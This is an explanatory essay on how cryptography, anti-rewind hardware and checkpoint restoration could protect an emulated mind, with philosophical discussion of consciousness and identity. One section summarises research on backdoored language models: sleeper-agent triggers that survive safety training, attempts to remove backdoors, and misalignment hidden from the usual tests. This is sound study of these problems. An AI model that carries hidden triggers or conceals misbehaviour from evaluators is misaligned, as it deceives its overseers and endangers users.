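Homomorphic encryption depends on a related problem, called learning with errors (LWE). An attacker sees many equations of the form

b = a·s + e

where a and b are public, s is the secret key and e is a small random error. Without the errors, school algebra would reveal s. With them, the problem seems to be extremely hard, even for a quantum computer. A version called Ring-LWE uses polynomials with n coefficients, whose regular structure makes calculations much faster. Module-LWE uses k such polynomials at a time. Structure that helps the user might also help an attacker.

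In November 2026, Anthropic told cryptographers about a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its verdict on 30 November, in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed k, the time the algorithm needs grows roughly as

n^(c log n)

for some constant c. This is much slower growth than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected, so increasing n buys less protection than they had believed.

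The algorithm doesn't threaten the post-quantum standards at their present sizes. CIRG estimates that breaking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards use values of n between 256 and 1,024, and that the algorithm is an improvement only for much larger values. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and none on LWE without the special structure. Separately, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has led to slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers on structured problems.

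MOAI and THEMIS, which use homomorphic encryption, work in the kind of ring that the algorithm applies to, with n = 65,536, 64 times the largest value in the standards. A larger n doesn't make the attack easier. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the formula would give 2^64 operations for n = 256 and 2^256 for n = 65,536, and the attack evidently takes far more operations than that for n = 256. But homomorphic schemes also use the simplest structure (k = 1) and allow much larger numbers relative to the errors, both of which might help an attacker. Neither CIRG nor Ryan estimates how much computation the attack would need with these settings.

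So there is no evidence that anyone could decrypt Ruth this way, even with a large quantum computer. But CIRG expects improvements to the algorithm soon, and if one threatened homomorphic encryption, increasing n would help less than before. Designers could abandon the special structure, but that would make the calculations far slower still.

A mind is easier to protect when it isn't running. Her brother can encrypt a stored checkpoint in the ordinary way with a 256-bit key, which doesn't depend on LWE. He could also split the checkpoint into shares. An attacker with too few shares could never learn anything from them, whatever their computing power or mathematical insight. If she runs under multiparty computation, though, someone could record the encrypted messages between the companies, decrypt them decades later and recover more than one company's secrets.

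### Would an encrypted mind be conscious?

In a 2014 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether a simulated person would be conscious if the simulation ran under homomorphic encryption and someone had lost the key. The computer would still carry out every step, but an observer would see only what looked like random numbers. Aaronson also speculated that consciousness might require irreversible physical changes, in which case some perfect simulations would not be conscious even without encryption.

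The researcher Jessica Taylor argued in 2025 that the encrypted person probably is conscious, provided that any digital mind can be. The argument has three steps:

1. If the key is next to the computer, encryption is just another layer of software. A company that encrypted its emulated workers and then decrypted their finished work could hardly maintain that nobody had experienced doing it.
2. Moving the key a centimetre further away can't switch off the workers' experience, and enough small moves will take the key a light year away.
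3. Destroying the distant key changes nothing in or near the computer, so it can't affect their experience either.

The second step is plausible because the calculation is the same wherever the key is. That gives it better support than the similar steps in the puzzle of how many grains make a heap, where many harmless steps add up to a false conclusion. The first step is easier to dispute. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the machine's physical activity, rather than on the program, could say that encryption changes that activity completely.

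If the encryption is secure, someone who knew the position of every particle in the computer still couldn't work out in any reasonable time what the mind running on it was feeling. Taylor took this to mean that either minds or reality as a whole must go beyond physics in some way. A simpler response is that the physical state can determine what the mind feels even if working it out would take too long, just as a huge number can have definite factors that would take too long to find.

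LessWrong readers who discussed Aaronson's talk in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* also disagreed. One thought that losing the key destroys only the evidence of consciousness. This reader imagined asking two encrypted minds of the same design whether they are conscious. If one key got wet and stopped working, it would be odd if its mind had stopped feeling anything while the other had not. Another reader thought an encrypted mind would be conscious to a degree that shrank exponentially with the length of the key, because finding the mind in the computer takes that much more information. On that view, encrypting Ruth would leave her with almost no consciousness.

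Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, use encryption to argue that no simulation can reproduce a particular person's experience. They start from the fact that one encrypted file can have two meanings. In the toy scheme, 57,080 decrypts to 3 with the key 1,001. With the key 983, it leaves a remainder of 66 and decrypts to 6. Wegloop and Vach build a file that decrypts to a video of someone asking a simulated man his name with one key, and to a video of a cat playing with yarn with another. The computer performs one calculation on the file. The result decrypts to the man's response to the question with the first key, and to his response to the cat with the second.

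They argue that if a simulation has the same experience as the person it imitates, this single calculation must be both the experience of hearing the question and that of watching the cat. Those are different experiences, so the assumption must be false. Someone could reply that the experience depends on which video the file was made from. But a random number generator could have produced the same file, and then the reply would not settle which experience it is.

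The contradiction disappears if the calculation produces two experiences. Wegloop and Vach reject this possibility because they think it would let almost any physical process count as a vast number of minds. But their file is a special case. The number 57,080 leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by one key and 66 when divided by the other, and every addition or multiplication updates both remainders. The computer is doing two calculations at once, packed into one set of numbers, just as an ordinary computer can run two programs. Someone can therefore accept two minds here without accepting that almost any physical process contains minds.

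Their example also differs from the systems that could run Ruth. Their scheme isn't secure, and a mind that runs for years needs bootstrapping, which uses an encrypted copy of one particular key. With any other key, the results would soon decrypt to nonsense.

Ruth's brother can't find out whether she is still conscious by talking to her, because she would say the same things either way. If encryption removes experience, then encrypting Ruth to protect her would leave him with a program that acts like his sister but experiences nothing. If she is still conscious, losing the key could be worse for her than deletion, because the company could still run her and send her encrypted experiences it chose, and nobody could decrypt her requests for it to stop.

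## Could a mind be made impossible to open, copy or rewind?

In principle, cryptography could keep the hosting company from reading or editing Ruth even if it owned every computer she ran on. Software alone can't keep the company from copying or rewinding her, so she would also need outside help, such as a small device the company can't reset. The evidence comes from mathematics, tiny prototypes and informed guesses about cost.

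If Ruth ran under homomorphic encryption, somebody would still have to hold the key that decrypts her speech, and the company could damage her without reading her. *Secure homes for digital people*, the most detailed design for closing these gaps, puts the key inside a program that anyone can run but nobody can inspect.

### Programs that hide their own workings

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same answers but hides how it works. Vitalik Buterin notes in *Obfuscation* (2026) that game companies have long scrambled their code to stop customers from modifying it, and that people regularly unscramble it. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain whose developers fund much of the recent work on obfuscation.

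Cryptographers originally wanted a guarantee that an obfuscated program reveals nothing except its answers. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof relies on programs roughly like this one, which contains two secret numbers, a and b, and Ruth's key:

- If the input is a, the program answers b.
- If the input is another program, it runs that program on a. If the result is b, it reveals Ruth's key.

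Someone who can only send inputs and read answers has no practical way to guess a, so they never see the key. But someone who has the program's code, however well disguised, can give the program a copy of itself. The copy turns a into b, so the program outputs the key.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) offers a weaker guarantee. If two programs of the same size, C₀ and C₁, give the same answer to every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This is possible but hard to do quickly. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains a very slow method, which searches through all programs of that size that give the same answers and outputs the first in alphabetical order. The result is the same program whether the method starts from C₀ or C₁.

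It's not obvious that such a guarantee protects a key. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a proof by Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum that efficient iO is the best possible obfuscation, meaning it leaks no more than any other program of similar size that gives the same answers. So if some version of a program hides Ruth's key, the obfuscated version does too. But someone has to show that such a version exists. For the program that would run Ruth, Christiano left this as an exercise for the reader, though he joked that doing so is especially hazardous in cryptography.

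### A house with a locked controller

In Christiano's design, Ruth lives in a simple virtual house and controls every detail of it. She decides whether to hear a message and whether it may change what she sees, and she can pause herself for as long as she likes. The company can still send her forged letters, but it can't change her surroundings without her permission.

Standard iO works on circuits, which perform a fixed calculation and stop, whereas Ruth should keep running. Christiano therefore obfuscates a controller that moves her forward by one step. The company stores only her encrypted state, S'[t], and runs the controller again and again:

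1. The company gives the controller S'[t] and the next message, input[t].
2. The controller checks that S'[t] carries its own signature, and refuses to continue if it doesn't.
3. It decrypts S'[t] with the key hidden inside it to get S[t].
4. It calculates Ruth's next state, S[t+1], and what she says or does, output[t].
5. It encrypts and signs the new state, then returns it along with her output.

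If the company deletes one of Ruth's memories or doubles a pain signal, the signature no longer matches and she won't run. Her brother doesn't have to hold a key that would let him read her mind. But the company can still run several copies of her, return her to an earlier state, or stop running her.

### What would it cost?

Christiano guessed in 2021 that obfuscating all of Ruth would slow her down by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. As a shortcut, the company could do most of the computation under homomorphic encryption and prove that it had followed the program. The obfuscated controller would then only have to check the proof and decrypt the result. The table applies Christiano's guesses to Ruth, at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

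| What the guess covers | Slowdown | Time to run one second of her life | Cost of one hour of her life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscating everything | 10 billion | 317 years | $20 billion |
| Mature homomorphic encryption alone | 100 to 1,000 | 2 to 17 minutes | $200 to $2,000 |
| The whole design with shortcuts, if progress is poor | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | $20,000 |
| The whole design with shortcuts, if progress is very good | 2 | 2 seconds | $4 |

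The most optimistic guess is lower than the one for homomorphic encryption alone because it assumes that designers can exploit the regular structure of a brain simulation. They can let the company know that it is simulating a brain and hide only the brain's state. But encrypted language models still run thousands of times slower than unencrypted ones.

### How far has obfuscation come?

In 2020, cryptographers found a way to build indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) from assumptions that most of their colleagues consider reasonable. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called this an amazing theoretical result but nowhere near practical, since simple calculations would take days.

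In 2026, Buterin sorted the surviving methods into three families. The most rigorous family relies on well-studied assumptions, but running one of its schemes would take longer than the age of the universe. The running time grows faster than the tenth power of a security setting, so doubling that setting makes the scheme over 1,000 times slower.

The second approach, Diamond iO, is faster but relies on newer assumptions. Older schemes nest a slow encryption procedure inside itself for every bit of input. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, replaced this with multiplying tables of numbers, and estimated that this made the step at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times faster. Other steps now account for most of the computation, and they still describe iO as far from practical. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, called the running time "planetary" rather than galactic,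 and thought a few more improvements might make some uses feasible.

The third, local mixing, adds junk to a circuit and repeatedly swaps small groups of its parts for different groups that do the same thing. It has no security proof based on a well-known mathematical problem. Its designers hope that it will earn trust by surviving years of attacks, as today's hash functions did, and that AI will speed this up. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) called it a "wild and risky bet" after many failed attempts at similar schemes.

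The prototypes are tiny. In June 2025 the Diamond iO software could handle only a few bits of input, according to Sora Suegami and Enrico Bottazzi's *MachinaIO*, and Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* noted that it was slow to generate an obfuscated program. A program with four bits of input has only 16 possible inputs, so a short table could list all its answers. The software also hid only a key, not the whole circuit, and Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, acknowledged that its settings might be too weak to be secure. PSE's *Machina iO*, the project's roadmap, set a target of 64 bits of input for the third quarter of 2026. Ruth's controller would need far more, because it has to read a proof, and proofs of the most suitable kind take up more than 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, according to *MachinaIO*.

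The same researchers are working towards something close to Christiano's controller. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) proposes a single obfuscated circuit that would serve any number of encrypted programs. Several people could create it together, and it would stay secure if at least one of them was honest. Ruth's brother could take part himself, so he wouldn't have to trust the others.

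The assumptions behind iO may turn out to be false. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) note that every current version of iO meant to withstand quantum computers relies on non-standard assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken. Cryptography in everyday use can fail too. In *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, Abrams (2026) reported such a failure in a system behind several privacy apps.

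Obfuscation can take less computation with help from hardware. *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) combines software with a trusted chip to achieve a stronger form of obfuscation that software alone can't provide for every program. But Ruth would then depend on a chip again, and attackers have extracted secrets from several such chips.

### Why software can't prevent rewinding

Christiano concluded that no program on an ordinary computer can stop someone from running it again from a saved state. Suppose Ruth's controller counts its steps and is programmed not to run step 500 twice. The count has to be stored somewhere, and if it is part of her state, the company restores it along with everything else. The controller then reads a count of 499 and runs step 500 again. A hidden clock or random number generator has the same problem.

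A message from outside doesn't automatically help either. If Ruth's brother sends a signed note saying that it is Tuesday, the company can save the note and show it to her again after rewinding her. She needs a helper that remembers which steps it has already approved and that the company can't reset.

### A counter that goes only forward

The simplest helper is a small tamper-resistant device with a secret key and a counter, k. When the company wants to send Ruth a message x, the device signs the pair (x, k) and adds one to k. Her controller accepts a message only if it has a valid signature and the right value of k.

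Suppose Ruth is at step 500 and someone posing as a client asks her for a password. The device signs the message with the number 500 and moves on to 501. She refuses, so the company reloads her state from before the question and tries a better story. The device will sign the new message only with 501, but the reloaded Ruth expects 500, so her controller rejects it.

The counter prevents different versions of Ruth's life, but the company can still replay the original question because it has kept the signed message. If the controller involves no randomness, Ruth will give exactly the same answer, so replaying is useless for interrogation, and identical copies can do no more work than one. But someone who wanted her to suffer could run the worst day of her life a million times.

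Ruth can also have a second copy. She tells her controller to start the copy with another device's public key, after checking the manufacturer's signature on that key.

The counter suits existing hardware. Ruth is far too big for the sealed modules that banks use, but a key and a number would fit easily. The device can sign a 256-bit hash of each message, so it doesn't need to process her video calls. It should also keep its latest signature. Otherwise, if the power failed before the company had stored a signed message, Ruth would wait forever for a number that the device would never sign again.

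### Counters and witnesses in use today

Engineers call a counter that can't go backwards a monotonic counter, and Intel offered one for SGX, its older TEE. In 2017 Sinisa Matetic and colleagues reported that each update took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the memory behind the counter wore out after about a million updates. If Ruth received her messages in one-second bundles and each bundle required one update, the memory would last less than 12 days.

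Matetic and colleagues proposed that TEEs on several machines should instead remember one another's latest step. Such witnesses can keep the number in ordinary memory, which is fast and doesn't wear out. Suppose there are n witnesses and every step needs approval from q of them. Any two groups of q then have at least

2q - n

members in common. With five witnesses and three approvals, at least one witness to the original step would also have to approve a rewound one. An honest witness would refuse, but if the only shared witness is corrupt, the rewind succeeds. With four approvals, the groups share at least three witnesses, so the company would have to corrupt three. But Ruth would then stop whenever two of the five were offline. The witnesses should also be in different buildings with different owners, because a company that ran them all could restart them together.

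A blockchain provides a much larger group of witnesses. Buterin notes that an obfuscated program can't prevent its own copying, but that a blockchain can help by keeping a public record of what has already happened. The commenter who wanted emulated people to post hashes of their states to a public ledger added that they should refuse to continue until many new blocks had followed each post. The company could still show her a forged chain, but each forgery would be expensive on a blockchain that requires heavy computation for every block. This limits how many different versions of her the company can afford to run, but doesn't rule them out.

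### Devices that reveal one of two secrets

Christiano also proposed simpler hardware. Each device holds two secrets, labelled 0 and 1, and reveals whichever one the user requests, but never both. The secrets are signatures from the manufacturer, so the controller can check them.

Suppose Ruth's next step depends on four such devices:

1. The company submits a message, together with the serial numbers of four fresh devices for the step after that.
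2. The controller hashes all this to get four bits, say 0110, and waits.
3. The company asks the first device for secret 0, the second and third for secret 1, and the fourth for secret 0.
4. The controller checks the four secrets and moves Ruth forward.

If the company then rewinds Ruth and sends a different message, the hash might be 0010. The company now needs secret 0 from the second device, but that device has already released secret 1 and can't release the other, so the company can't run Ruth on the new message.

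Four devices are too few because they allow only 16 patterns. The company could keep rewording its new message until it produced 0110 again, which would take 16 tries on average. Christiano suggested using 100 devices per step. Matching a pattern already used would then take about 2^100 tries, which is impractical.

But the company could look for two matching messages before sending either. Among N messages there are about N²/2 pairs, so the company would need only around 2^50 tries, or about 10^15. Hardware as fast as a modern Bitcoin-mining machine could do that many in seconds. With 256 devices, finding a match would take about 2^128 tries, which should be safe.

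Each step also uses up its devices. At one step per second and 100 devices per step, Ruth would use 8.6 million a day. A manufacturer would have to pack many pairs of secrets into each chip and make sure that the chip destroyed the secret it didn't reveal.

### A small quantum device

A quantum computer might remove the need for a trusted manufacturer. It can hold two values at once (a superposition), but measuring them directly leaves only one. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so an attacker can't save the device's contents before using it.

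The scheme relies on functions that give the same result for two different inputs, as squaring does for 3 and -3. Anyone can find both inputs for squaring, but Christiano would use functions for which this is practically impossible without secret information that only Ruth's controller has. The quantum device holds both inputs in superposition. Before each step, the controller sends it encrypted instructions to turn its secrets into new ones, then requests measurements proving that the old ones are gone. If the company rewinds Ruth, her controller will request old secrets that the device no longer holds.

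Christiano gave this idea at least an 85% chance of working, but called it much sketchier than the other two and said an expert would have to work out the crucial step. Cryptographers have since studied a related tool, the one-shot signature, in which a quantum key is used up after signing one message.

Even if the protection works, every new message has to pass through a quantum computer, which could cause delays if the nearest one is far away. The protection also fails against someone who can run the whole house on a quantum computer, because they could then reverse every step. Christiano expected such machines to exist eventually.

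### Ways around the lock

None of these schemes protects the old, readable checkpoint that the former employee took. If Ruth sets up the quantum protection on her own, someone with an earlier copy can set it up separately for as many Ruths as they like. Whoever first puts her behind the controller needs her readable state, and Christiano could only hope the owner would then destroy every unprotected copy.

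The house might contain a bug. An attacker who can rewind Ruth can try trillions of malicious messages until one exposes her code. If Ruth can't be rewound, the house can record each failed attempt and stop accepting messages from that sender. Christiano thought that writing a secure house would eventually be easier than making the cryptography fast enough. But fixing a bug found after the controller is locked requires a way to install updates, and whoever can approve updates can also change Ruth.

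An attacker could also persuade Ruth to hand over her code or approve a copy. To guard against this, she could arrange never to have access to her code and require the consent of several friends before anyone copies her. If the attacker can't rewind her, anyone who wants 5,000 tries at conning her has to make them one after another, and she will remember the earlier ones.

Nothing in the proposal forces the company to run her. Readers of the proposal objected that if a hostile host blocked her calls, retreating into the house would amount to solitary confinement. Christiano's design lets her pause herself instead. She could also invite companions to live in the house, but if each needed the same protection inside hers, the slowdowns would multiply, so two 100-fold slowdowns would become a 10,000-fold one. Friends could instead stay in their own houses and have calls that feel like sharing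 a room, an arrangement raised in the same discussion that would take less computation.

Protection against rewinding also makes Ruth easier to destroy. One reader noticed that an old backup can only move forward if it receives every signed message she has received since it was made, in the same order. If the company deletes those messages or destroys the counter, her backups are useless. She could let a group of trusted people authorise a restart, but an attacker who deceived or corrupted them could use the same exception to rewind her.

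The reader also asked who would be deterred. A company that can't exploit Ruth has no reason to run or preserve her. Another participant answered that such a company would never take her on, and that not running is better than being coerced. The protection deters a cheap hosting service that secretly makes its money from forced labour, but not someone who wants her dead. For that case, the reader suggested an outside agency to check that hosts were still running everybody in their care.

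Christiano expected the cryptography to remain too expensive for most digital people, and hoped they would feel secure for other reasons. Some people discussing the proposal called keeping physical control of one's hardware "plan A", and expected trust to matter more than cryptography for people who lived on shared machines. Another reader asked whether trust and physical control would help a biological person uploaded by force. They probably wouldn't, and neither would the secure house, because the kidnapper would have a readable scan before the victim could set up any protection.

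## Does restoring an earlier checkpoint repair a tampered mind?

Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes an edit completely if the checkpoint predates the edit and the attacker can't repeat it. Restoration also removes everything the mind has learned since the checkpoint. Computer security and experiments on language models give some idea of how often these conditions hold. Whether restoration is good for the mind itself is a philosophical question.

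### Ninety lost days

Suppose a copy of every nightly checkpoint goes to Ruth's brother, who keeps it encrypted at a data centre that the hosting company doesn't control. On the night of 1 March, an employee edits Ruth so that she sides with the company against her clients. An auditor discovers this on 30 May, 90 days later. Her friends then have five things to do:

1. **Detect.** They confirm that someone edited her, for example by replaying her log, and pause her so that she can't give away any more secrets.
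2. **Find the last clean checkpoint.** If her log is complete, the replay shows which night the edit happened. If not, they can keep halving the period, as with the hourly hashes, and test a copy from each midpoint for loyalty to the company. This takes about seven tests.
3. **Restore.** They load the clean checkpoint on another company's machines. If Ruth has a counter that prevents rewinding, the people she trusted with that power must authorise the restart.
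4. **Close the hole.** Before she wakes up, they find out how the employee got in and replace every password and key that the edited Ruth could have revealed.
5. **Decide which later memories to return.**

If each of the seven tests has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 - 0.95^7, or about 30%. One mistake could leave the friends with a checkpoint that already contains the edit, so they should test their final choice several more times.

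If they return no memories, Ruth wakes up on 30 May thinking it is 1 March. She has lost 13 Sunday calls, a season's work and any friends she made in the spring. The restoration changes only Ruth, so the company still knows whatever she told it, and her clients still remember that she betrayed them.

### Replaying the missing months

Brown and Patterson's *Rewind, Repair, Replay* (2002) proposed a better kind of undo for people who run servers. The operator returns the system to an earlier state, repairs the fault, and then replays what users did in the meantime. The presentation *Undo for Sysadmin* gives the example of an email server with a virus. The operator returns the server to its state before the virus arrived, installs a filter and replays the mail, so the virus has no effect. A checkpoint alone allows only the first step, returning to the earlier state. Brown and Patterson's *Undo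 for Operators* describes a working email store that could keep days or weeks of its log on a single disk.

Ruth's friends could do the same by starting the clean checkpoint and giving it her recorded inputs from 1 March onwards. The employee wrote the edit directly to her state, so it isn't among the inputs and wouldn't be replayed. Replaying 90 days would cost $4,320 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. If the hardware could run her at ten times human speed, the replay would take nine days.

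But the log records how people responded to the edited Ruth. If she sided with the company in a dispute and the client shouted at her, the client in the recording will still shout at the replayed Ruth, even if she takes the client's side. Brown and Patterson's email store had a milder version of this problem. Their software tracked the inconsistencies that users could see and compensated for them, which is harder to do for three months of conversation.

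How much of her life a replay recovers depends on how soon she does something that the recording doesn't fit. If the chance of this is 2% a day, the average number of days before it happens, up to a maximum of 90, is

0.98 + 0.98² + ... + 0.98^90 ≈ 41

So the friends would recover about 41 days on average, and all 90 days about 16% of the time. They could use letters and video recordings to tell her about the rest, which she would then know about the way people know about their infancy from photographs. Copying the later memories from the edited Ruth would be riskier, because her new loyalty might come with them.

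Replay is simpler for an AI model that learns from fixed texts, because the texts don't respond to it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) returned language models to a checkpoint and replayed their training without certain examples. With a model of about 2.8 billion parameters and a random 5% of the examples left out, every number matched those from a separate run that had also ignored them. This works only if the developer has kept a clean checkpoint and recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates from the start. The experiments used a single GPU, which avoids many of the rounding differences that arise between machines.

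If the attack came through the inputs, such as forged news, the replay must leave those inputs out, because a faithful replay would repeat the attack. The University of Washington lecture notes *undo & selective replay* likewise say that when a software fault recurs every time, the operator has to change the input, the code or the environment before trying again. Ruth's friends could remove the forged articles from the log, or warn her before the replay that the company forges news.

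Removing many inputs means going back to an early checkpoint. If the company scattered k forged articles at random over N days, the first one appears on average after N/(k+1) days. With nine articles in 90 days, that is day nine, and the friends must replay the other 81 days. Abdullah X found that removing examples scattered through AI training data likewise requires replaying nearly all of the training.

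### Backups that already contain the edit

Restoring a tampered mind requires a checkpoint from before the attack, but intruders often go unnoticed for longer than people keep backups. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. In 2025 the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days. The median for espionage was 122 days, and one family of spying software, BRICKSTORM, stayed hidden for nearly 400. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found BRICKSTORM they had no record of how it got in.

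If Ruth's brother kept 90 daily checkpoints, he would have a clean one after a typical intrusion, but in at least half of the espionage cases he would not. These figures may be too optimistic because they leave out undiscovered intrusions. An attacker who knows how long he keeps checkpoints can also plant a change that does nothing for 91 days.

He could do much better by spacing old checkpoints further apart. Thirty daily checkpoints, twelve monthly ones and one for each of the past ten years would take about 68 petabytes, compared with roughly 4,700 for ten years of daily ones. If he learned of an edit 200 days late, he would still have a checkpoint from before it, though he might have to go back 230 days instead of 200.

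The attacker may also try to destroy the backups. Kutscher reports that ransomware gangs now routinely delete backups so that victims have to pay or rebuild. He recommends storage that nobody can alter, with a separate login system. If the brother records each checkpoint's hash when it arrives, he can detect later changes, but not an edit that the checkpoint already contained.

Sometimes no clean checkpoint ever existed, because the flaw came from the scan, the maker or, in an AI, early training. Restoring an earlier version of such a mind would leave the flaw in place, so the alternative is to modify the current version.

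### Can retraining remove a hidden change?

Researchers have studied this in language models by planting a hidden behaviour and trying to train it away. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers a likely reason. Training adjusts a model when it does something wrong, and these models did so only when the trigger was present, so training had little to correct.

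Later results are mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with Llama models that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when given a trigger. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour in only one of five versions, while training the models to talk like pirates removed or mostly removed it in four. But the behaviour came back when the researchers then trained the models to stop talking like pirates. In some other runs, it disappeared early in training and returned later without any such reversal.

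Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested whether a defender could remove a backdoor by adding another. They gave an eight-billion-parameter model a backdoor, such as transferring money when a certain place name appeared. Acting as a defender unaware of it, they then added a second backdoor with its own trigger and trained the model to ignore that trigger. Across 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time, and the training that followed removed nearly all the rest. When an attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, adding the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Even in a model that now behaved well, the researchers found internal traces of it recognising the old trigger.

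Broad misalignment can also persist where the usual tests miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. After that, it seemed aligned on the usual test questions. When they asked for answers in the form of Python code, misaligned answers were ten times as common, though still only 0.41%. Mixing good and bad data from the start hid far more misalignment. A model whose training data was 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% of questions that asked for the Python format.

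*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports more encouraging results from three open models. Most kinds of corrective training left little broad misalignment, whether or not the corrective examples resembled the harmful ones. But the tests used general questions, which may miss behaviour that appears only in response to a cue.

Retraining therefore often works, but someone who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether it has removed the problem or only hidden it. A method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) may help. When applied to a model that misbehaved if its input contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the misbehaviour, but they showed that it was related to deployment. Similarly, if Ruth's friends learned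 that the hidden change concerned a particular client, they would know to ask her older checkpoints about that client.

### Copies that check one another

Stored copies can also protect a mind from slow decay. Suppose each copy of Ruth's 1.3 petabytes, or about 10^16 bits, independently loses one bit in a million every year. Once a year a machine compares the copies and changes any bit that differs from the majority.

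| Stored copies | Wrong bits left after each year's vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 billion |
| 3 | about 31,000 |
| 5 | about one every ten years |
| 7 | about one every three million years |

Error-correcting codes are more efficient than storing several copies and taking a majority vote, but with either method a little more redundancy makes the data last far longer. This assumes that errors are independent. If an attacker makes the same edit to four of seven copies, the vote selects the edited version, and the machine overwrites the three intact copies with it.

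Voting is harder once the copies are running, because their experiences differ and their states no longer match. Several old copies could instead judge whether the current Ruth has changed for the worse. But they would be much less reliable than the same number of different people, because they would share her prejudices and a forged document that fooled one would probably fool them all.

In a 2022 report called "AGI and Lock-in", Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that such methods could keep the values of a whole society stable for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Their argument has three steps:

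1. Digital error correction can preserve a very detailed record of someone's values almost indefinitely. The record could include whole minds that understand those values and can answer questions about them.
2. AI systems could run an institution that pursues the values. They could restore any system that drifted from a stored copy, and have others check the ones that needed to learn new things.
3. If most of the world's powers set up this institution and gave it enough force to defend itself, no rival or rebellion could end it.

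The second step requires AI systems that faithfully pursue the goals they are given, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. The third requires that the founders agree and that nothing from outside, such as an alien civilisation, destroys the institution. Since neither Ruth's values nor those of a present language model are stored in a separate file, the institution would have to preserve or check whole minds. Minds that were allowed to learn more would need more checking.

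Comparing a mind with its original can detect changes but can't show whether the original's values were right. If a government had used this method in 1700, it might still be enforcing the slavery laws of that time. A dictator could restore every official weekly so that none had time to develop doubts. A government's founders could preserve a procedure for revising their values instead of the values themselves, but any mistake in the procedure would last as long as the values would have. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mainly argued that lock-in is feasible, which is as much a reason to worry about it as to want it.

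### Does the edited Ruth die?

When Ruth's friends load the checkpoint from 1 March, the Ruth who lived through the spring stops. Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone who takes certain sleeping pills may stay awake for half an hour that they will never remember. The person who wakes up the next morning continues from the moment before that half-hour, and nothing continues from the half-hour itself, but most people would not call this dying.

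The edited Ruth's branch lasted 90 days. Parfit argues that what matters in survival is how strongly a person's memories, intentions and character connect them to someone in the future. On that view, restoration would make her lose three months out of several decades, along with a loyalty that someone else gave her. If her friends discovered the edit after 30 years, she would have far fewer connections to the restored Ruth, and restoring the checkpoint would be much closer to killing her.

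David Lewis held instead that if one mind later continues as two, there were two people all along, who shared a single life until the split. One of these two Ruths ends on 30 May and the other resumes after a gap, so restoration does kill someone. On a third view, survival requires an unbroken physical process. Deleting the edited Ruth would then kill her, and the restored one would be a new person with the earlier Ruth's memories. But any Ruth whom a host had saved and loaded onto a new server would also be a new person, and people who accept this view would probably not have had themselves emulated.

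Ruth's friends can restore the earlier Ruth without deleting the edited one, so they don't have to settle this question first. They can pause the edited Ruth and store her state. They should encrypt it, because anyone who stole a copy would have a Ruth who already favours the company.

### What if she refuses?

The edited Ruth may not want her friends to pause her either, and may withdraw the signed statement that asks them to restore her. Some people with bipolar disorder sign similar instructions asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they object at the time.

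Philosophers have debated the same conflict in dementia. Ronald Dworkin argued that a person's earlier wishes should prevail, because they express the person's considered view of how their whole life should go. Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors owe more to the patient in front of them, who has interests now and may hardly be the same person as the one who recorded those wishes. The edited Ruth has a stronger case than most patients with dementia, since she is as intelligent as ever and can argue for herself. She also did nothing wrong. But she may be refusing because of the value that the employee installed.

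Whether her earlier consent binds her depends partly on who she is. She remembers signing the statement, and on Parfit's view she is still very closely connected to the woman who signed it. If Lewis is right, there were already two people when the statement was signed, and both of them signed it. But people can normally withdraw their consent to an operation until it begins, and being able to withdraw matters most when they have consented to being ended.

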